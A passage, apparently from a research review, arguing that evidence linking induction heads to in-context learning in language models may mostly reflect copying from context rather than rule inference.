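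The ability to infer a rule from examples therefore does not seem to depend on strong induction heads or on their sudden appearance. The accounts explain when a network starts to copy from its context, which is only one of the abilities people call in-context learning in language models.

In the same study, Olsson and colleagues' measure of the gain from context rose suddenly in the ordinary model. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden rise disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly. Chen and colleagues had found that removing or duplicating high-influence samples changed the induction head and a similar measure of gain together, and they presented this as causal evidence that induction heads underlie in-context learning. But if the gain consists largely of copying, their result links the head to copying and leaves open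 whether it contributes to anything else.
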